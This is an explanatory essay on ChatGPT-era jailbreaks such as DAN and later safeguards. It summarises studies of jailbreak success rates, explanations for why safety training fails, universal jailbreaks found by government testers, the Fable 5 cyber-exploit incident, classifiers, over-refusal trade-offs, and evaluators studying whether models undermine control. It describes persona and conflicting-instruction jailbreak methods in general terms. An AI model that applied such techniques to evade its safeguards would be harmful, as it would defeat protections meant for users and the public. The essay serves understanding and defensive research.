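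The work has also become grimmer. Albert compared jailbreaking to a video game, whereas The Guardian's *Meet the AI jailbreakers* (2026) describes people who do it to test safety and suffer heavy emotional strain. One of them, Valen Tagliabue, got ChatGPT and Claude to give information about lethal pathogens.

### Published values and public input

OpenAI has gone furthest towards meeting Albert's demand for published values. In 2024 it released the first Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document has hard rules that users cannot override, such as those against helping to make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that they can. If a user asks the chatbot to insult them, for instance, it should generally do so despite a default against abuse, and some of DAN's users wanted little more than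 that.

The document leaves out the training recipe and some internal policy distinctions. It also partly describes behavior OpenAI is still aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the document, because training cannot cover every situation and a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Outside testing is therefore more useful than it was in 2023. When a chatbot refuses a political question, a user can now check whether OpenAI intended the refusal, and testers can use jailbreaks to find where the model departs from the published rules.

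Public input has been more limited. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, much the same subjects the jailbreakers had focused on.

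OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and set others aside. It chose the prompts, used its own model to interpret the rules, and had its staff decide which changes to make. Participants did not review the final proposals. OpenAI was open about most of these limits and wrote that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it still made the final decision. Albert asked for transparency and input, and OpenAI has provided a good deal of transparency and allowed some input. He also asked why OpenAI gets to decide at all, which OpenAI does not answer in either document.

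Albert now works for an OpenAI competitor. His newsletter's author page lists him as head of developer relations at Anthropic, which also keeps its leading models closed.

### Outside testers

Kumar wanted OpenAI to be more open about red-teaming and to use a larger team "with people from diverse backgrounds and jobs". OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to a version without the usual guardrails, which no amateur in 2023 had. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

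In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

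Critics told NPR that the program offered much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

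Even with these restrictions, the assessors can examine training and internal models that Kumar could never have accessed. But they are a small group of specialists, and Apollo and Transluce mostly study what models do without a user pushing them to. Ordinary users trying to talk a chatbot into something could still find problems that neither organization is looking for.

### Open-weight models

People who distrust a closed model now have strong alternatives in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI, using a different index,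 found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger.

Sutskever's prediction that everyone would soon see open-sourcing as unwise has therefore failed. OpenAI itself released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented to a Harvard class, lists it in a timeline. This does not prove that Sutskever's safety worry was wrong, since companies may release weights for business reasons, and the refusals in those models are still easier to remove than ChatGPT's.

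Downloadable weights also give researchers less than Schmidt and Luccioni wanted. Lambert distinguishes them from open source, which includes the training data and code, and cites OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example. Such models are exceptions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. OpenAI has not become much more forthcoming about its closed models either. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's values can now download another model and retrain it without writing a jailbreak, but usually won't know what text that model was first trained on.

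## OpenAI's patches and later tests of the safety training

In early 2023, OpenAI responded to jailbreaks mainly by training ChatGPT further. MIT Technology Review reported in March that the company had updated ChatGPT several times since November and was using a technique called adversarial training (quoted in Willison, 2023). In this technique, one chatbot plays the attacker and writes text meant to make another chatbot break its rules. OpenAI then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping that the model would learn to ignore them.

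This would explain much of what DAN's users saw. A prompt that thousands of people had copied from Reddit was an obvious example to train on, and the next update could make it fail for everyone. But a learned refusal is only a tendency, so training on one prompt may not stop the next one. If the model learns to refuse only a character called DAN with a stock of tokens, a character with another name and no tokens may still work. Training it to refuse any role that comes with permission to break rules would block more new prompts, but may also make it worse at writing villains.

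Motherboard's two requests to DAN and its retest of Kumar's prompts were far too small a sample to show how well this worked. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, and the company NetApp later ran a test large enough to give some idea.

### A year of jailbreaks, counted

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. The prompts included 1,405 jailbreaks, 79 of them from Albert's Jailbreak Chat. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one, so Motherboard's word "amateurs" fits most of these users. But the users of 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

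Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by wording. The group containing the original DAN and its close variants was the earliest and most widespread, but it stopped spreading after October 2023. They thought continued patching might be the reason.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They also had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, including fraud and financial advice. They asked the model every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of malware did not count as an answer to how to build it. The attack success rate is the share of questions that the model answered by this standard. The researchers also asked the same questions with no jailbreak, which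 provides a baseline essential for interpreting the results.

The table gives the average success rates Shen and colleagues found for eight of the subjects, using the March 2023 versions of both models.

| Subject | GPT-3.5, no jailbreak | GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | GPT-4, no jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | 0.013 | 0.544 |
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.093 | 0.623 |
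| Malware | 0.087 | 0.640 | 0.073 | 0.568 |
| Hate speech | 0.133 | 0.587 | 0.240 | 0.512 |
| Physical harm | 0.113 | 0.603 | 0.120 | 0.469 |
| Legal opinion | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.836 |
| Financial advice | 0.800 | 0.746 | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.910 |
| Average of all 13 subjects | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.442 | 0.685 |

On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 0.685, but this overstates how often jailbreaks defeated the safety training, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of the "forbidden" questions were mild. One asked for a series of campaign emails addressing the concerns of different groups of voters, and GPT-3.5 wrote them without a jailbreak. A jailbreak sometimes made the model less helpful with such requests, because it was playing a character who had no interest in writing emails.

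The jailbreaks also had a larger effect on serious requests than the overall average suggests. On the first five subjects in the table, GPT-3.5 answered about 8% of questions without a jailbreak and about 60% with one. Safety fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse most of these requests when asked plainly, but an ordinary jailbreak prompt from Reddit or Discord removed more than half of that protection.

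Even 60% understates what a determined user could do, because sites such as Jailbreak Chat ranked jailbreaks by votes, so users didn't have to pick one at random. Five of the 55 prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result also did not depend much on testing popular prompts, since a random sample of 129 jailbreaks from the smaller groups had an average success rate of 0.644 on GPT-3.5. However, the success rate does not measure whether an answer was correct, and DAN was known for making things up.

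The GPT-4 results are hard to reconcile with Albert's statement to Xiang that the new model no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks. Many of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected asked the model to play a character, yet the prompts' average success rate was the same on the release-day version of GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did only slightly better on the five serious subjects, where jailbreaks got answers to about 54% of questions.

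Albert may still have been right about the prompts he tried. The study includes jailbreaks from the rest of 2023, and people may have written some of those specifically for GPT-4. He was also probably using the ChatGPT website, while the researchers used fixed versions that OpenAI offers to developers, which may behave differently. But the study does rule out the broader claim that GPT-4's training had stopped role-play from working as a jailbreak method.

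### What the patches achieved

OpenAI kept older versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could test the same jailbreaks on three versions. The average success rate barely changed between the March version (0.685) and the June version (0.671), but it fell to 0.103 on the version of 6 November, where about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 0.1.

To explain the drop in November, Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that responds to the jailbreak itself, whatever the user asks afterwards. When they attached some of the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, the model refused those too. In February, DAN had answered the same sum with a swear word. The model had probably not become better at recognising harmful requests, because without a jailbreak it answered 42% of the forbidden questions, about the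 same as before.

That is a sensible way to stop a prompt that thousands of people are pasting, since few people need DAN for arithmetic. But the protection carried over poorly to reworded versions of the same prompts, and DAN's users had been rewording theirs since December 2022.

Separate moderation filters did not make up for this. Shen and colleagues tested three on GPT-3.5, and the best, OpenAI's own, lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only 0.091. It did much better against the most effective jailbreaks, cutting their success rate from 0.994 to 0.563, perhaps because those produced the most openly harmful text. A filter that checks the model's reply can catch a slur or a threat more easily than a calm paragraph of harmful advice.

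### Why the training left gaps

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety fine-tuning fails. The first is that developers train a model to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can present a request so that the model can refuse only by ignoring instructions or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Kumar had described his own prompt similarly, as setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Wei and colleagues also classed DAN as an example of this conflict, because it buries the request under detailed instructions for playing a character, and the model has been heavily trained to follow instructions.

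The second reason is that safety fine-tuning covers a narrower range of text than pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to understand requests in many unusual forms, but the examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer and mostly look like ordinary requests. If a request takes a form that the model understands but the safety examples didn't cover, the model may answer as though it had no safety training.

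There is reasonably good evidence for the first explanation. When the researchers inverted the instructions in one of their jailbreaks, so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to any of the requests tested. This suggests that the jailbreak had worked because of the conflict, and not just because the prompt was long or strange. The researchers also used both explanations to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time. These attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the companies' own red-teaming, even though the companies had used such examples to train their models.

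Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. A larger model trained towards the same aims would have the same conflict, and it might be able to respond to even more kinds of request that its safety examples do not cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Later evidence supports them on model size. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. The two were barely related, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is encouraging, because a company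 can decide to put in more effort.

### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some companies had put much more work into preventing jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests to a model. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, while breaking the second took an expert more than seven hours and required inventing a new attack. A novice would presumably need much longer, so someone like Walker, who wrote DAN in an hour and a half, would be unlikely to break the second system in an evening.

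Even so, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its testers can have considerable advantages over the public. For work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without some of the guardrails, and turned off certain protections so that they could test the others separately. A jailbreak found with such help does not mean that an amateur could find one. But the time experts need to find a jailbreak may not remain a good measure of difficulty, since in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

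The seven-hour result also comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to jailbreak models on other subjects, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The better-defended systems no longer rely mainly on the model's own refusals. Companies add classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. They do the same job as the moderation filter of 2022, but companies now build them for particular dangers. In June 2026, a jailbreaker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic replied that its classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not turn them off. The company also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the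 outputs he published, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. A persona like DAN works on the model, and there is no particular reason why it should also work on a classifier that does not adopt the persona.

OpenAI has also improved the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and uses automated attackers to search for others. This is similar to the method it was using on ChatGPT in early 2023, but the attackers are much better and OpenAI now has a record of old failures to test against.

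A refusal rate of 91.5% is still not enough if people can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the figure is for a set of test requests. The risk from repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, since many attempts give the company many chances to notice the user.

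### The cost of blocking more

Stronger safeguards also block people who mean no harm, which was one of the DAN creators' main complaints. In a recent example from June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release. The controls also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

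Anthropic tested the same tasks and found that many less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. By its account, the jailbreak gave nobody a new ability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

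Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the line still does not reach anything dangerous. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is a reasonable trade for a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, but it means that a low rate of successful jailbreaks does not show that a company has become better at telling good requests from bad ones, since it may be refusing more of both.

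Newer models have eased this trade-off, however. The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor without refusing more harmless ones. Neither company expects to stop jailbreaks entirely. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them, which is close to what Willison suspected four days after ChatGPT's launch.

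The companies have also become more selective about which jailbreaks they treat as important. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however widely it spreads. DAN was extremely easy to find and worked on many subjects, but it mostly produced swearing, slurs and conspiracy theories, which would not help with a cyberattack.

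The best recent measurements therefore cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the Motherboard stories were mostly about offensive text. Companies have less reason to spend heavily on preventing offensive text, and they now allow some of it. The seven-hour result doesn't show how long it takes to get a chatbot to argue for deporting Mexicans, which may still be only a few minutes.

### Removing the material from training

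Jernite had argued that safeguards added after training are inherently limited, and that developers could do better by starting with cleaner data. The universal jailbreaks support the first point, although added safeguards have improved more than DAN might have suggested. Cleaner data has become more important with open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals and switch off classifiers more easily than they can teach a model a skill it never learned.

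The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while still letting it learn useful ones. It is not yet clear how precisely developers can do this.

Moonshot recently removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model. Refusals had not been enough for its previous open-weight model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reported. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking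 skills*).

The filtering lowered the score, but the rest of the new training raised it about six times as much. One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how a program works already has much of the knowledge needed to break it, and Moonshot was very unlikely to remove programming from a model it sells partly for coding. The filtering also did little to keep hacking ability from attackers, since DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored 85.7% on the same test.

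This is discouraging for filtering as a defence against hacking, but it is not a fair test of Jernite's proposal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks in pre-training, whereas Jernite wanted developers to choose better data from the beginning. Jernite was also talking about abusive language, which may be easier to separate from useful knowledge than hacking is. To test the proposal properly, a developer would have to pre-train two otherwise identical models, one without the abusive text, and try the same jailbreaks on both.
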